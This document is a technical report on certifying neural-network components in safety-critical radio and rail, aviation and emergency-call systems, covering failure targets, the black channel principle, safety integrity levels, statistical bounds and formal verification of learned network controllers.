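# Statistical assurance for certifying learned components in safety-critical communication systems

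## Learned components in communication systems and why they are hard to certify

Statistical assurance is safety evidence obtained by testing a system on a sample of situations and calculating from the results how often it may fail. It matters most for learned components, which are parts of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Most learned components are neural networks, chains of simple arithmetic steps with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights to values that give good results on the training examples. Engineers are now designing such components into mobile and radio networks, some of which carry messages on which lives depend. Before equipment for such networks enters service, an authorised body usually has to certify that it meets the safety requirements for its use. The established certification methods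 suit software that people wrote line by line.

### When a lost message is dangerous

A communication system is safety-critical when a wrong, late or missing message can contribute to death or injury. The harm from a missing message depends on what happens at the receiving end without it.

In the level of the European Train Control System that uses continuous radio, a trackside computer sends each train a movement authority, which is permission to run as far as a stated point. *Systematic Cybersecurity Risk Analysis of European Rail Traffic Management System* (Darowski, Peters and Lautenschlager, 2026) describes the link that carries it. The radio is GSM-R, a railway version of second-generation mobile telephony, which a 5G-based system is due to replace. A safety layer above the radio, made of conventional software, attaches a 64-bit authentication code to every message so that the receiver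 can reject a corrupted one. Random corruption would match the code about once in 18 billion billion attempts. A poor radio connection therefore tends to cause late or missing messages, and a train that receives nothing for too long will normally brake. Delays must still be short. *A Survey on Future Railway Radio Communications Services* (2020) gives a limit of 500 milliseconds for end-to-end delay and 300 milliseconds for a handover, the switch from one base station to the next.

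Stopping trains is also disruptive. In July 2026 a failure at the Australian operator Telstra cut the 4G link between drivers and controllers on a 9,600-kilometre rail network, and the rail company's fail-safes halted every train on it. One regional operator's trains carried satellite phones as a backup. According to Information Age's *Telstra outage shouldn't have stopped trains*, these also failed because they kept switching back to the 4G network, which still connected intermittently. Future trains may also have less room to stop. Hofer, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026), in *Communication Technologies for Intelligent Transportation Systems*, discuss virtually coupled trains, which run as if joined together while radio messages synchronise their braking. A late message would become a problem much sooner for these trains.

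Aircraft cannot stop in the air, so procedures must replace a safe state. On 4 January 2026, Greek controllers lost radio contact with most planes. Reuters' *Greek airspace blackout linked to old systems, not cyberattack, report says* (2026) describes an eight-hour outage during which authorities cleared the airspace. Investigators blamed ageing equipment that had lost synchronisation. AVweb's *Probe Cites Aging Systems in Greek Airspace Radio Failure* reports that they rated the event low risk and that aircraft already flying carried on normally.

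Factory systems are more like the railway case. A wireless emergency-stop button, or a sensor that halts a robot when someone steps into its cell, normally sends "all clear" messages continuously, and the machine stops if they stop arriving. A poor link therefore interrupts production, while the main danger is a stale or false "all clear".

An emergency call has no safe state at all. If it fails, the ambulance does not come.

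### The Optus emergency-call failure

On 18 September 2025 Triple Zero, the Australian emergency number, stopped working for many customers of Optus, the country's second-largest telecommunications company. Shortly after midnight, engineers at its contractor Nokia had isolated a firewall for an upgrade without diverting the traffic that ran through it. Ordinary calls soon went through other gateways, but each emergency call needed a new registration, and most did not get one. An independent review, which Optus commissioned from the infrastructure executive Kerry Schott, counted 605 callers over almost 14 hours. About 75 per cent could not connect, and two of those calls ended in deaths (Manekar and Lahiri, 2025, *Inquiry into deadly Optus emergency call outage found failures in firewall upgrade*). A government official had earlier linked the outage to three deaths (Chisholm, *Senate Estimates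 Opening Statement*). The communications regulator, ACMA (2026), has since taken Optus to the Federal Court, alleging 1,005 breaches of its emergency-call obligations.

Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025) lists the ten mistakes identified in the review of the outage, none of which involved a learned component. Engineers missed planning meetings, chose a procedure that lacked the diversion step, rated the change as "no impact" and assumed an alarm was a side effect of the work. The post also disputes the review's verdict of carelessness, arguing that the engineers correctly followed a procedure that three reviewers had approved.

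Two details of the Optus outage are still relevant to learned components. First, phones that cannot reach their own network should move to a rival's, but only 66 callers got through that way. Optus had earlier cut the time limit on call attempts from 600 seconds to 10, to help one model of phone that had trouble reconnecting. TelSoc reports that the shorter limit appears to have made a successful move to another network less likely during the outage. Conventional settings, too, can therefore cause problems in situations nobody tested. Second, Optus monitored emergency calls as a national total, which hid a failure that affected only some states.

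### Where neural networks sit in a radio system

A radio signal reaches its receiver along several paths, some direct and some reflected, and the copies interfere with one another. This interference distorts the signal, and the distortion changes whenever the phone or the train moves. Channel state information (CSI) describes the distortion at a given moment, and a receiver needs it to correct the signal. Usually, the transmitter sends symbols the receiver already knows, called pilots, and the receiver obtains CSI by comparing what arrives with what was sent.

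Neural networks can do much of this work. *Ten Years of Deep Learning for Wireless Communications* (Ye, Li and Juang, 2026) describes networks that estimate the channel and recover the data in one step, and that handle hardware distortions the textbook formulas leave out. Other networks compress CSI. In CsiNet, an early example, the phone compresses its channel description into a short code, and the base station reconstructs the description from it. Networks can also predict the channel a few milliseconds ahead, which is useful on a fast train because a measurement is out of date before the system can use it.

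Other learned components make choices. A base station with many antennas can aim its signal in narrow beams, and a neural network can pick a promising beam from a few measurements instead of trying them all. A learned scheduler decides which devices may transmit, when, and on which frequencies. For setting transmission power, Ye and colleagues cite a neural network that imitates a slow iterative algorithm and gives nearly the same answers with far less computation. A handover network uses recent signal measurements to decide when a device should change base stations, and to which one.

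Learned components that choose actions pose a harder safety problem than those that decode signals. If a learned decoder gets a packet wrong, a conventional checksum will almost always catch the error, and the packet is treated as lost. But if a learned controller orders a handover two seconds late, no checksum will catch the mistake, because the command is valid, and it becomes apparent only when the link drops.

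Deep unfolding is a middle way between handwritten algorithms and free-form networks. Engineers turn each iteration of a known algorithm into one layer of a network and let training adjust selected parameters. Ye and colleagues give the signal detector DetNet as an example. A reviewer knows what each layer is for, but the trained parameters still come from data.

### Certification, conformance and acceptance

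Radio equipment already goes through a great deal of testing, and it is easy to mistake one kind of approval for another.

A conformance test checks that a device meets the minimum performance that a technical standard sets. To test a phone, for example, a laboratory sends it standardised signals with standardised fading and noise, and measures whether enough data gets through. Passing shows that the phone will work acceptably with other makers' equipment. It is not a safety approval, because the test does not assess how a lost packet would affect a train.

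Acceptance is the customer's own decision that a product or service is good enough to use. Finland, for example, plans to run train control over public 4G and 5G networks, and *Estimating Cellular Network Delays in Finnish Railways* (2025) describes a nationwide measurement campaign to find out whether those networks are fast enough. The networks easily met the older railway limits on delay, but meeting the newer limits may require more investment. The campaign covered only 2,000 kilometres of line in one transmission mode, and the researchers used machine learning to estimate delays on the rest, so part of the evidence about the networks came from a learned model.

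To certify a product or system for a stated use, the certifying body starts from the hazards and decides whether the safety requirements are met. A radio link can be quite unreliable and still form part of a certified system, provided something else deals with its failures. *Unleashing the Potential of LTE for Next Generation Railway Communications* (2024) gives the coverage requirement for GSM-R as a usable signal at least 95 per cent of the time over 95 per cent of the area. That would be unacceptable for a brake, but it is tolerable for the radio because the safety layer and the train's own supervision handle the gaps.

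### Why tracing requirements to code fails

A handwritten handover rule might switch to the strongest neighbouring base station if the signal from the current one stays below a set level for half a second. An engineer can trace this rule to the requirement behind it, the lines of code that carry it out and the tests that exercise each branch. The main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe), relies on this traceability. Testers also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests have run. Code that no test reaches is a warning that either a test is missing or the program does something that no requirement calls for.

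When a neural network replaces the rule, the program that runs it is a short loop of multiplications and additions. A reviewer can trace that loop to a requirement to "run the network" and learn nothing about when the train will change stations. The weights determine that, and no individual weight corresponds to a requirement. Coverage, which should expose untested behaviour, also stops being useful. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can yield 100 per cent coverage.

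The difficulty starts with the requirements. Much of a network's behavior depends on its training examples, and if those include no tunnels, the gap may not be documented anywhere. In *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications*, Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues suggest writing requirements for the dataset, as one would for software, and scrutinizing the data as closely as the rest of the design. This makes the data traceable to the intended use again, but how the data determine the network's weights remains opaque.

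SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), a statement of concerns numbered AIR6988, examines whether the standards used to approve safety-critical airborne and ground-based systems are compatible with machine learning. EUROCAE, the European standards body for aviation equipment, issued the same report as ER-022. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues' summary, the report concluded that traditional development assurance is not sufficient on its own. The traditional methods still work for the processor, the loop that runs the network and the record of which version is installed. The statement covers only aviation, where regulators have since begun to draft their own rules, but the reasoning applies wherever approval depends on tracing requirements into code, as it does for railway software.

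### A fixed network is not random

A neural network with fixed weights gives the same output for the same input, as Forsberg and colleagues state, so non-determinism does not explain why such networks are hard to certify, though it is sometimes given as the reason. Bezzecchi and colleagues call the outputs "neither random nor unpredictable". However, two training runs usually produce different networks, and the arithmetic can differ slightly between the computer used for training and the one on board. Response time can vary too. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (2026) rules out ordinary processors and graphics cards for onboard use partly because of their "non-deterministic latency". This latency affects when the output arrives, and different hardware can fix it.

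The remaining uncertainty is about how the component behaves on inputs nobody has tried. A handover network that takes in ten signal measurements, each with 128 possible values, has about 10²¹ possible inputs. A computer that checked a million per second would need about 37 million years to check them all.

A handwritten rule that takes the same ten measurements has just as many possible inputs as a neural network, but it is easier to test because it divides them into a few regions with clear boundaries. A tester can check both sides of each boundary and argue from the code that the rule behaves the same way throughout each region. A neural network usually divides its inputs into a great many regions, with boundaries that nobody specified and few people can interpret. Forsberg and colleagues note that changes too small for a person to see can make an image network fail completely. A correct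 result on one input is therefore weak evidence about nearby inputs, unless someone can prove a link between them.

### Failure rate, confidence and distribution shift

If nobody can check every input, the next best option is to estimate how often the component fails on the inputs it will receive in operation. This failure rate can be expressed per handover, per packet or per hour. Failures are random even when the component is deterministic, because its inputs depend on the traffic, the weather and the route.

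A test measures the failure rate only roughly. Suppose a handover network fails on average once in every 100 handovers. A team that tests 100 handovers has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no failures (0.99^100) and might wrongly conclude that the network is flawless. With 300 handovers, the chance of seeing no failures falls to about 5 per cent. The team could therefore run 300 handovers and declare the failure rate below 1 per cent only if none fails. This procedure would wrongly pass networks with a failure rate of 1 per cent or more at most about 5 per cent of the time, so its confidence level is 95 per cent. The 1 per cent is a statistical bound, an upper limit on the failure rate computed from data.

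The bound describes how often the network may fail, while the confidence level is how often such a test gives the correct verdict. "95 per cent confidence" therefore does not mean that 95 per cent of handovers succeed, or that this particular network has a 95 per cent chance of being good enough. That chance would depend on what one believed about the network before the test.

A bound on the failure rate assumes that the test handovers resemble those in service. Distribution shift occurs when conditions change and this resemblance is lost. Suppose a network fails in 1 of every 1,000 handovers on open track and in 1 of every 5 in tunnels. If tunnels account for 1 per cent of handovers, the overall failure rate is about 0.3 per cent. If a new timetable raises their share to 20 per cent, the rate rises to about 4 per cent, even though the network's weights have not changed. Even if the original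 test was sound, its bound no longer holds. A bound therefore needs a statement of the speeds, radio environments, equipment and traffic for which it holds.

The figures in that example are invented, but the effect is well known. Ye and colleagues warn that a learned power-control function is reliable only while its training data represent the conditions of use, and that a change in network layout or demand can cause errors. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* reports that fault detectors trained in one setting often perform much worse at other speeds or loads. Most of the studies it surveys used data from a single operator or data that outsiders cannot obtain, so it is unclear how well the same models would work on other operators' trains.

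## Setting the failure target and writing the claim

A failure target is the highest failure rate a component may have. It should be based on the harm a failure can cause, so engineers start with the accident they want to prevent and work down through the system, identifying at each level what else would have to go wrong for the accident to happen. They consider the neural network's test results only after this analysis.

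### From an accident to a number

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives a failure target for a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. A camera films the ground ahead and a neural network detects the sign. The pilots should see the sign themselves, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure, and aviation guidance allows minor failures a probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour. Pai uses a fault tree, a diagram of the component failures that can combine to cause a hazard, to set the network's share at 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. Pai assumes that a flight passes two such signs on average, and so halves the figure to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.

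The network examines 12 images of each sign, and conventional software confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six. The warning therefore fails only if the network misses the sign in seven or more images. If it misses each image with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of that is

P(no warning) = Σ C(12, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(12 − k), summed over k = 7 to 12,

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. The result reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵. A network that overlooks the sign in one image out of ten is good enough for this system, which would be hard to guess from the 10⁻³ at the start.

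The weak point is the assumption that misses are independent. All 12 images show the same sign in the same light, so whatever hides it in the first may well hide it in the rest. In the extreme case, the network misses either all 12 or none, and the probability of failure is 0.1, which is 500 times the target. Radio links have the same problem because their losses also tend to cluster.

Aviation guidelines deliberately assign no failure probability to conventional software. Developers instead justify trust in it by following a rigorous process. Pai argues that a learned component can have a failure probability, because its errors occur as often as the inputs that trigger them.

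### The black channel principle

Engineers who trace a railway or factory accident back to the radio link often find that they need to trust the link very little, because of a design rule called the black channel principle. The designer treats everything between two safety devices as a black box that may do anything to a message, and relies entirely on a safety layer at each end. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard 61784-3 for safety messages on industrial networks (IEC, 2021) is based on this principle.

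The railway counterpart is EN 50159, whose new edition, *EN 50159:2026* (2026), reached its formal approval vote in 2026. The preceding draft, *prEN 50159:2025* (2025), describes the transmission system as "not trusted, or not fully trusted". It lists dozens of causes of failure, from misaligned antennas and fading to lightning and wiretapping, but they produce only seven basic errors. A message can be repeated, lost, inserted, reordered, delayed, corrupted or forged to look authentic. A designer who defends against all seven does not need to know which cause produced an error. A neural network in the radio adds another cause but no new type of error.

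Suppose a learned component handles a handover badly while a trackside computer is sending movement authorities to a train. The computer gives each message a sequence number, a time stamp and a code calculated from the contents and a secret key. Message 41 is lost. Message 42 arrives twice, first through the old base station and then through the new one, and message 43 arrives several seconds late. The safety layer on the train detects the gap at 41, discards the second copy of 42 and rejects 43 if its time stamp is too old. If no valid message arrives before a time-out expires, the train brakes.

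Engineers still have to choose the time check carefully. A learned scheduler might let a queue grow slowly, so that messages keep arriving at regular intervals but each is older on arrival than the last. A time-out that measures only the interval between messages would never expire. IEC (2024), the current consolidated edition of the industrial standard, includes this kind of slowly increasing latency among its examples. Time stamps or feedback messages from the receiver to the sender can reveal it.

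The railway draft also covers networks that route messages "in accordance with a program not known to the user". A railway that rents capacity from a public operator already depends on software its engineers have never read. For the safety layer, a neural network that nobody can interpret is much like that software.

The black channel principle applies only if the properties of the network count towards performance "but not for safety", according to BSI's *Railway applications*, the British edition of an earlier standard for open networks. In the newer draft, "trusted" describes anything whose properties serve as evidence in the safety demonstration. So if a safety case relies on a learned component's low failure rate to show that an accident is unlikely, the component is trusted, and the black channel argument no longer covers it.

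### Safety integrity levels

Functional-safety standards grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. For functions in continuous use, the general standard IEC 61508 assigns each level a range of dangerous failures per hour. The upper limit for SIL 4, the strictest level, is 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one dangerous failure in about 11,400 years of operation.

That budget covers the sensors, the logic and the brakes or motors as well as the link. Control Design, a trade magazine, puts the link's usual share at 1 to 2 per cent. The SIL 3 ceiling is 10⁻⁷ per hour, so a 1 per cent share is 10⁻⁹ per hour.

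No radio comes near such figures, but a safety layer on top of one can. The OPC Foundation, which maintains a common standard for data exchange between industrial machines, publishes the calculation for its safety layer. The layer attaches a 32-bit checksum to each message, which fails to detect a corrupted message with a probability of at most 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. The layer also makes the safety function practically unusable if errors occur more often than a set limit. At the strictest setting, the limit is one error in 600 minutes, or 0.1 per hour, so the rate of undetected errors is at most 0.1 × 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ = 4 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour. The last two columns below come from the OPC Foundation's *PFH and PFD values of a logical safety communication link*.

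| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, whole function | 1 per cent of the ceiling | Link errors tolerated | Undetected errors per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ | one in 6 minutes | below 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ | one in 6 minutes | below 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁹ | one in 60 minutes | below 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹⁰ | one in 600 minutes | below 4 × 10⁻¹¹ |

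The safety layer achieves this integrity but reduces availability. Integrity means that the messages the receiver accepts are genuine, correct and current, while availability means that the system works when needed. If a new learned receiver let through one corrupted message an hour, a SIL 4 function built this way would stay safe but keep stopping. After certain errors, a person also has to acknowledge the fault before the machine restarts.

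The checksum figure also assumes a binary symmetric channel, IEC's model for such calculations, in which every bit has the same chance of flipping, independently of its neighbours. A neural decoder that tends to turn a damaged message into a plausible but wrong one would not fit that model, so someone would have to show that the figure still held. A handover network does not raise this problem because it does not process the bits of a message.

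### When lateness is the hazard

The black channel principle requires a safe state that the system can enter when communication fails. An emergency call has no such state because delay or loss of the call is itself the hazard. The failure target therefore applies directly to the radio and the network, including any learned component in them.

Even on a railway, a time-out only limits how late a message can be. If a message shortens a movement authority, for example because of an obstacle on the line, the train may continue under the old authority until the message arrives, covering 44 metres every second at 160 km/h. The hazard analysis therefore has to assume that any message can be as late as the time-out allows. Virtually coupled trains would need very short time-outs, so many more radio interruptions would trigger the brakes.

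Some learned components sit where the safety layer cannot check them. The railway draft offers no protection against misuse, even unintentional, by authorised sources. If a neural network estimates a train's position and writes a wrong value into a message, the safety layer will protect that value all the way to the control centre. A learned compressor in the middle of the link could also introduce undetected errors if it unpacked each message, rebuilt it imperfectly and attached a new error-detection code. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules this out for air traffic messages in its data link guidance, *AC 90-117* (2017), under which communication providers must not regenerate the error-detection codes that the aircraft and the control centre use.

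A learned component may also share a processor with the safety layer and take memory or computing time from it. IEC's assessment guideline covers this under "absence of interference". The black channel argument justifies setting the neural network aside only if there is evidence that the network does not interfere with the safety layer in this way.

Availability also affects safety indirectly. The railway draft leaves availability out of scope but calls it a major aspect of operational safety. When the radio fails, staff have to move trains by manual procedures and can make mistakes, so frequent failures create more opportunities for human error.

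### Aviation's required communication performance

Aviation sets numerical targets for the link itself, called required communication performance (RCP). Over oceans, controllers and pilots exchange instructions as text messages, and how closely aircraft may fly depends partly on how quickly those exchanges finish. Each RCP level is named for a time in seconds. Under RCP 240, a controller who has no answer after 240 seconds must change to another procedure. That time includes 60 seconds for the pilot to respond and 30 for the controller, leaving 150 for the equipment.

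| Requirement | RCP 240 | RCP 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment delay, 99.9 per cent of exchanges | 150 s | 310 s |
| Equipment delay, 95 per cent of exchanges | 120 s | 260 s |
| Availability (aircraft and provider, each) | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Provider's unplanned outage duration limit | 10 min | 20 min |
| Provider's maximum number of unplanned outages | 48 | 24 |
| Provider's total unplanned outage time per year | 520 min | 520 min |
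| Malfunction of the aircraft system | 10⁻⁵ per flight hour | 10⁻⁵ per flight hour |

The last row, the integrity requirement, limits undetected errors. As on the railway, the link may be unavailable fairly often but may deliver false information only very rarely. The times are longer than the railway's 500 milliseconds because the aircraft are far apart and the exchange includes two people. A learned component in this link would have to meet its share of the requirement in every row, and exceeding one requirement would not make up for missing another.

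### Averages that hide long interruptions

The FAA's table limits both the number of outages and their total length because losing 520 minutes in one stretch is very different from losing them a few at a time. The same problem arises on a shorter timescale with packets, the small units in which networks send data. Engineers usually summarise a link by its average packet error rate, but this figure is close to useless for a learned component that decides handovers because it doesn't show whether the losses were consecutive.

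A train that should receive ten packets a second but loses 0.1 per cent of them will miss 36 out of 36,000 in an hour. If the losses are scattered, each leaves a gap of about a fifth of a second, which the safety layer will hardly register, but if all 36 are consecutive, the train receives nothing for 3.6 seconds, even though the average loss rate is the same.

Using the average to predict interruptions makes the error worse. If losses were independent, the chance of losing ten packets in a row would be 0.001¹⁰, or 10⁻³⁰, and a one-second interruption would almost never happen. On a real link, losses come in bursts, because a tunnel or a late handover affects every packet sent while it lasts. Handovers also take up a small part of the journey, so hours of good reception between them make handover failures hard to see in the average. Optus's national total of emergency calls hid a regional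 failure in the same way.

The definition of a metric can also hide bursts. For data links within the United States, the FAA requires a packet error rate below 10⁻⁵, but this rate counts only packets that arrive with an error or at the wrong address, not packets that arrive too late or never arrive. A handover that cut the link for a minute could leave the packet error rate at zero. The FAA covers these failures with separate requirements, including an availability of 0.9999 and restoration of service within 30 seconds. The error rate alone therefore omits the failures a learned component is most likely to cause.

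### From words to a measurable requirement

A requirement such as "handovers shall not disturb train control" is reasonable but too imprecise to test. Signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about measurements over time, can make it precise. *From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning* (Chen, Giustini and colleagues, 2026) applies this logic to mobile networks. The operator "always", written □, means that a condition holds at every moment in an interval, and "eventually", written ◇, means that it holds at least once. One of the paper's formulas requires that latency always stay below 100 milliseconds and that, from every time step, throughput exceed 50 megabits per second at least once in a window of six steps.

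For a handover, an engineer could write

□[0, 10 s] ◇[0, 1 s] (a valid packet arrives).

The formula requires that, at every moment in the ten seconds after the handover begins, a valid packet arrives within the next second. Scattered losses satisfy it but a long burst of losses violates it, regardless of the average loss rate. The test must also send packets steadily, because otherwise a gap might only mean that no packets were being sent.

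The logic can also measure by how much a requirement was met or missed. Chen and colleagues call this the robustness score, and for an "always" condition it is the smallest margin at any moment. If the time since the last valid packet must always stay below one second, a handover whose longest gap is 0.3 seconds scores 0.7, and one whose longest gap is 1.4 seconds scores −0.4. If scores fall towards zero, engineers have a warning before the first failure.

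The main contribution of Chen and colleagues is a way to learn such formulas when nobody knows which measurements matter. They start with recordings labelled good or bad. In one experiment, they simulated a person playing a game over a wireless network and recorded delay and queue length at 61 points over 13 seconds. A recording counted as good if the delay stayed below a threshold throughout and the queue was short in the last five steps. An algorithm then searched for formulas that separated the good recordings from the bad. Their method runs this search several times and returns a set of formulas that, with a chosen probability, contains at least one with the required accuracy. A second experiment used measurements from a radio testbed, labelled with quality scores from a commercial speed-test application.

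Learning a formula from user ratings would help with requirements that depend on human experience, such as whether an emergency operator can understand a caller on a poor line. It is less useful for train control, where the acceptable gap follows from the safety layer's time-out and the engineer can write the formula directly. A learned formula also leaves out whatever the users overlooked, and users rarely rate hazards.

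### The running example

The example for the rest of the report is a neural network that decides when a train's radio switches base stations, and to which one. All its figures are illustrative. The claim is:

> On the stated line, including its tunnels, at speeds up to 160 km/h and with the stated radio equipment, software version and traffic, at most 1 in 10,000 handovers interrupts the link to the train for more than one second. Tests show this with 95 per cent confidence.

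The claim has four parts. The first is the operating conditions it covers, and a new timetable or a different antenna can take the train outside them. The second is the definition of a failure, an interruption of more than one second, which is measurable with the formula above. The third is the failure rate, 1 in 10,000 handovers. The fourth is the confidence level, 95 per cent, which takes tens of thousands of handovers to reach.

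A failure rate per handover needs a rule for what counts as a handover. If the neural network fails to order a switch and the train drives out of range, no handover has taken place, so a careless count would omit the worst failure. This example therefore counts a required switch that never happens as a failed handover. Unnecessary handovers can also distort the rate. If the network switched back and forth between two stations without need, the added harmless handovers would lower the failure rate even though the train lost its link just as often.

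A rate per hour guards against that. A train that averages 120 km/h past base stations six kilometres apart makes 20 handovers an hour. A claim of at most 1 failure in 10,000 handovers therefore allows 20 × 0.0001 = 0.002 interruptions per train-hour, or one in 500 hours. A fleet of 100 trains, each running 15 hours a day, could have three interruptions a day. The time-out would determine how many of these made a train brake. At 40 handovers an hour, the same claim would allow twice as many interruptions, so the operating conditions should also state the handover rate.

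The SIL 4 ceiling is 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, and the interruption rate of 0.002 per hour is 200,000 times higher. If every interruption were dangerous, the neural network could fail in at most 1 of every 2 billion handovers to meet the ceiling, and no trial on a real railway could show that. The integrity claim, that the train almost never acts on a false or outdated message, therefore has to rest on the safety layer. The claim for the neural network is about availability, meaning how often the radio link is interrupted, and so how often trains may stop and staff may have to move them manually.

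## What can be proved about a neural network without statistics

The handover network has 10²¹ possible inputs, too many to test, but a proof can cover them all at once. The network only does arithmetic, so a program can work out its outputs over a whole range of inputs, much as algebra shows that x² + 1 is never negative without trying every x. Engineers call this neural network verification. It often takes seconds for small networks, so firm guarantees are possible. It is harder to find a statement that a solver can prove and that also matters for safety.

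### How a proof works

A verification query consists of a network, a region of inputs and a forbidden output. A solver searches the region for an input that produces the forbidden output. If it finds one, the engineer has a counterexample and can run it through the network to confirm the fault. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the network cannot produce the forbidden output anywhere in the region.

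Take a toy handover network with two inputs, the signal strength s of the current base station and the strength n of its neighbour, both on a scale from 0 to 1. It has one rectified linear unit (ReLU), a neuron that passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The network computes

z = n − s

h = max(0, z)

y = h − 0.2

and orders a handover if y is above zero. Suppose the train must stay with its station whenever s is at least 0.6 and n is at most 0.7. The forbidden output in that region is y > 0.

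The solver treats each line as a constraint. Only the second is nonlinear, so the solver splits it into two cases. If z is negative, h is 0 and y is −0.2, which means no handover. Otherwise h equals n − s, which is at most 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, so y is at most −0.1. Neither case allows a handover, so the requirement holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the region.

If the engineer extends the region to neighbours of any strength, the proof fails. With s = 0.6 and n = 1, y is 0.2 and the network triggers a handover. The handover may well be correct, since the neighbour is much stronger. The engineer has to decide whether to retrain the network or correct the requirement.

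Each ReLU can double the number of cases, so 48 of them give up to 280 trillion. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. Solvers avoid most of the case splitting by first calculating limits on the values inside the network. In the toy network, z lies between −1 and 0.1, so h lies between 0 and 0.1 and y lies between −0.2 and −0.1. These limits are enough to decide the property without splitting into cases.

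This shortcut, interval propagation, ignores how quantities depend on one another. If two neurons both have the value s and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.4 to 0.4. Over many layers, the limits can become too loose to be useful. Tighter methods enclose each ReLU between two straight lines and keep track of the original inputs. For the toy neuron, the upper line is h ≤ (z + 1)/11. These methods can still return "unknown" for a network that meets its requirement. Methods that split every remaining case reach a definite answer if they finish.

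### Proofs about learned network controllers

*Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) applied verification to three small controllers trained by trial and error. Aurora sets how fast a computer sends data into the internet, Pensieve chooses the quality of streamed video, and DeepRM assigns computing jobs to processors. These controllers suit verification because their inputs are few and meaningful, such as recent delays and loss rates, rather than the raw pixels of an image.

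A controller's decisions affect its later inputs, so a query about a single decision is not enough. The tool whiRL makes k copies of the network, links each copy's inputs to the previous copy's output, and searches for a bad sequence of k steps. This bounded search can find faults, but finding none within eight steps does not rule out one at the ninth.

*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) removes that limit with k-induction. A solver looks for k bad steps in a row from any starting point, including ones the system may never reach. If there are none, the system can never take k bad steps in a row, however long it runs.

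| Controller | Requirement | Bounded search | k-induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora, 48 neurons | In excellent conditions, do not keep the same rate forever | No counterexample up to 10 steps; seconds | – |
| Aurora | In excellent conditions, eventually send faster | Refuted; seconds | Proved; seconds |
| Aurora | Under heavy packet loss, slow down at once | Refuted; seconds | – |
| Aurora | Under heavy packet loss, eventually slow down | No counterexample up to 8 steps; hours for the longest | Proved; 4.5 hours |
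| Pensieve, 384 neurons | On a fast link, eventually leave the lowest quality | Refuted; up to about an hour | – |
| Pensieve | On a slow link, do not keep choosing high quality | No counterexample up to 8 steps; up to about an hour | Proved for download times of 4 to 15 seconds; 20 minutes |
| DeepRM, 20 neurons | When no processor or memory is free, start no job | Refuted; seconds | – |

The DeepRM result shows that a proof can reveal much more than a list of failed tests. Amir and colleagues proved within seconds that, when all the jobs in the queue are identical, the network always ranks starting job number 2 above waiting, however busy the machines are. The counterexamples therefore came from a fixed bias the network had learned toward one place in the queue, rather than from rare accidents.

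The two papers disagree about whether Aurora eventually speeds up in excellent conditions. Eliyahu and colleagues found a counterexample in which the network slowed to its minimum rate and stayed there. Different weights may explain the conflict. Amir and colleagues trained several Auroras on the same data until they earned similar rewards, and found that they behaved differently on unfamiliar inputs. The solver also could not handle Aurora's original smooth activation functions, so Eliyahu's team replaced them with ReLUs and retrained the network. A certifying body would therefore need the exact weights and query along with any proof, and a new proof after each retraining.

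### Training a network so that it can be verified

When a proof fails, the engineer has a counterexample but no obvious way to repair the network. *C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024), since retitled *Canopy*, made verification part of training. It started from Orca, a learned congestion controller with two layers of 256 neurons, which adjusts how much data may be in transit at once. The controller must not raise that amount when recent queuing delays are in the top quarter of their range, or lower it when they are in the bottom quarter. At each training step, interval propagation calculates the range of possible outputs, and the reward increases with the share of that range that meets the requirement.

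The team ran both controllers on 22 emulated network traces and tried to prove the requirement at every time step. For the retrained controller, the proof succeeded at 50 to 66 per cent of steps for long delays and 62 to 71 per cent for short ones. The original Orca's success rates were between about a sixth and a half of those. For a separate requirement, that a 5 per cent measurement error should change the output by no more than 1 per cent, success rose from under 5 per cent of steps to between 44 and 70 per cent. Training ran at about a fifth of its former speed.

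This is a large improvement, but a third to a half of the steps still have no guarantee. Some of those steps may be harmless, because interval propagation overestimates the range of possible outputs. The verifier varied only the delays and fixed the other inputs at the values observed in the traces, so the share of steps with a proof is a test result and could differ for other traffic.

### Neural receivers and random noise

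Neural receivers, which use networks for some or all of the data recovery, are harder to verify because they take in hundreds of noisy values at once. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) verifies a learned decoder that turns received radio symbols directly into an image. It also lists earlier proofs for antenna selection, traffic prediction and power control. *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* (2026) applies formal verification to a related kind of link under deliberate interference. Formal verification has been applied less to beam selection. *Digital Twin-Assisted Explainable AI for Robust Beam Prediction in mmWave MIMO Systems* (2025) compares each new input with similar training examples to judge whether to trust a prediction, which can expose a jammer's signals but does not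 prove anything about the network.

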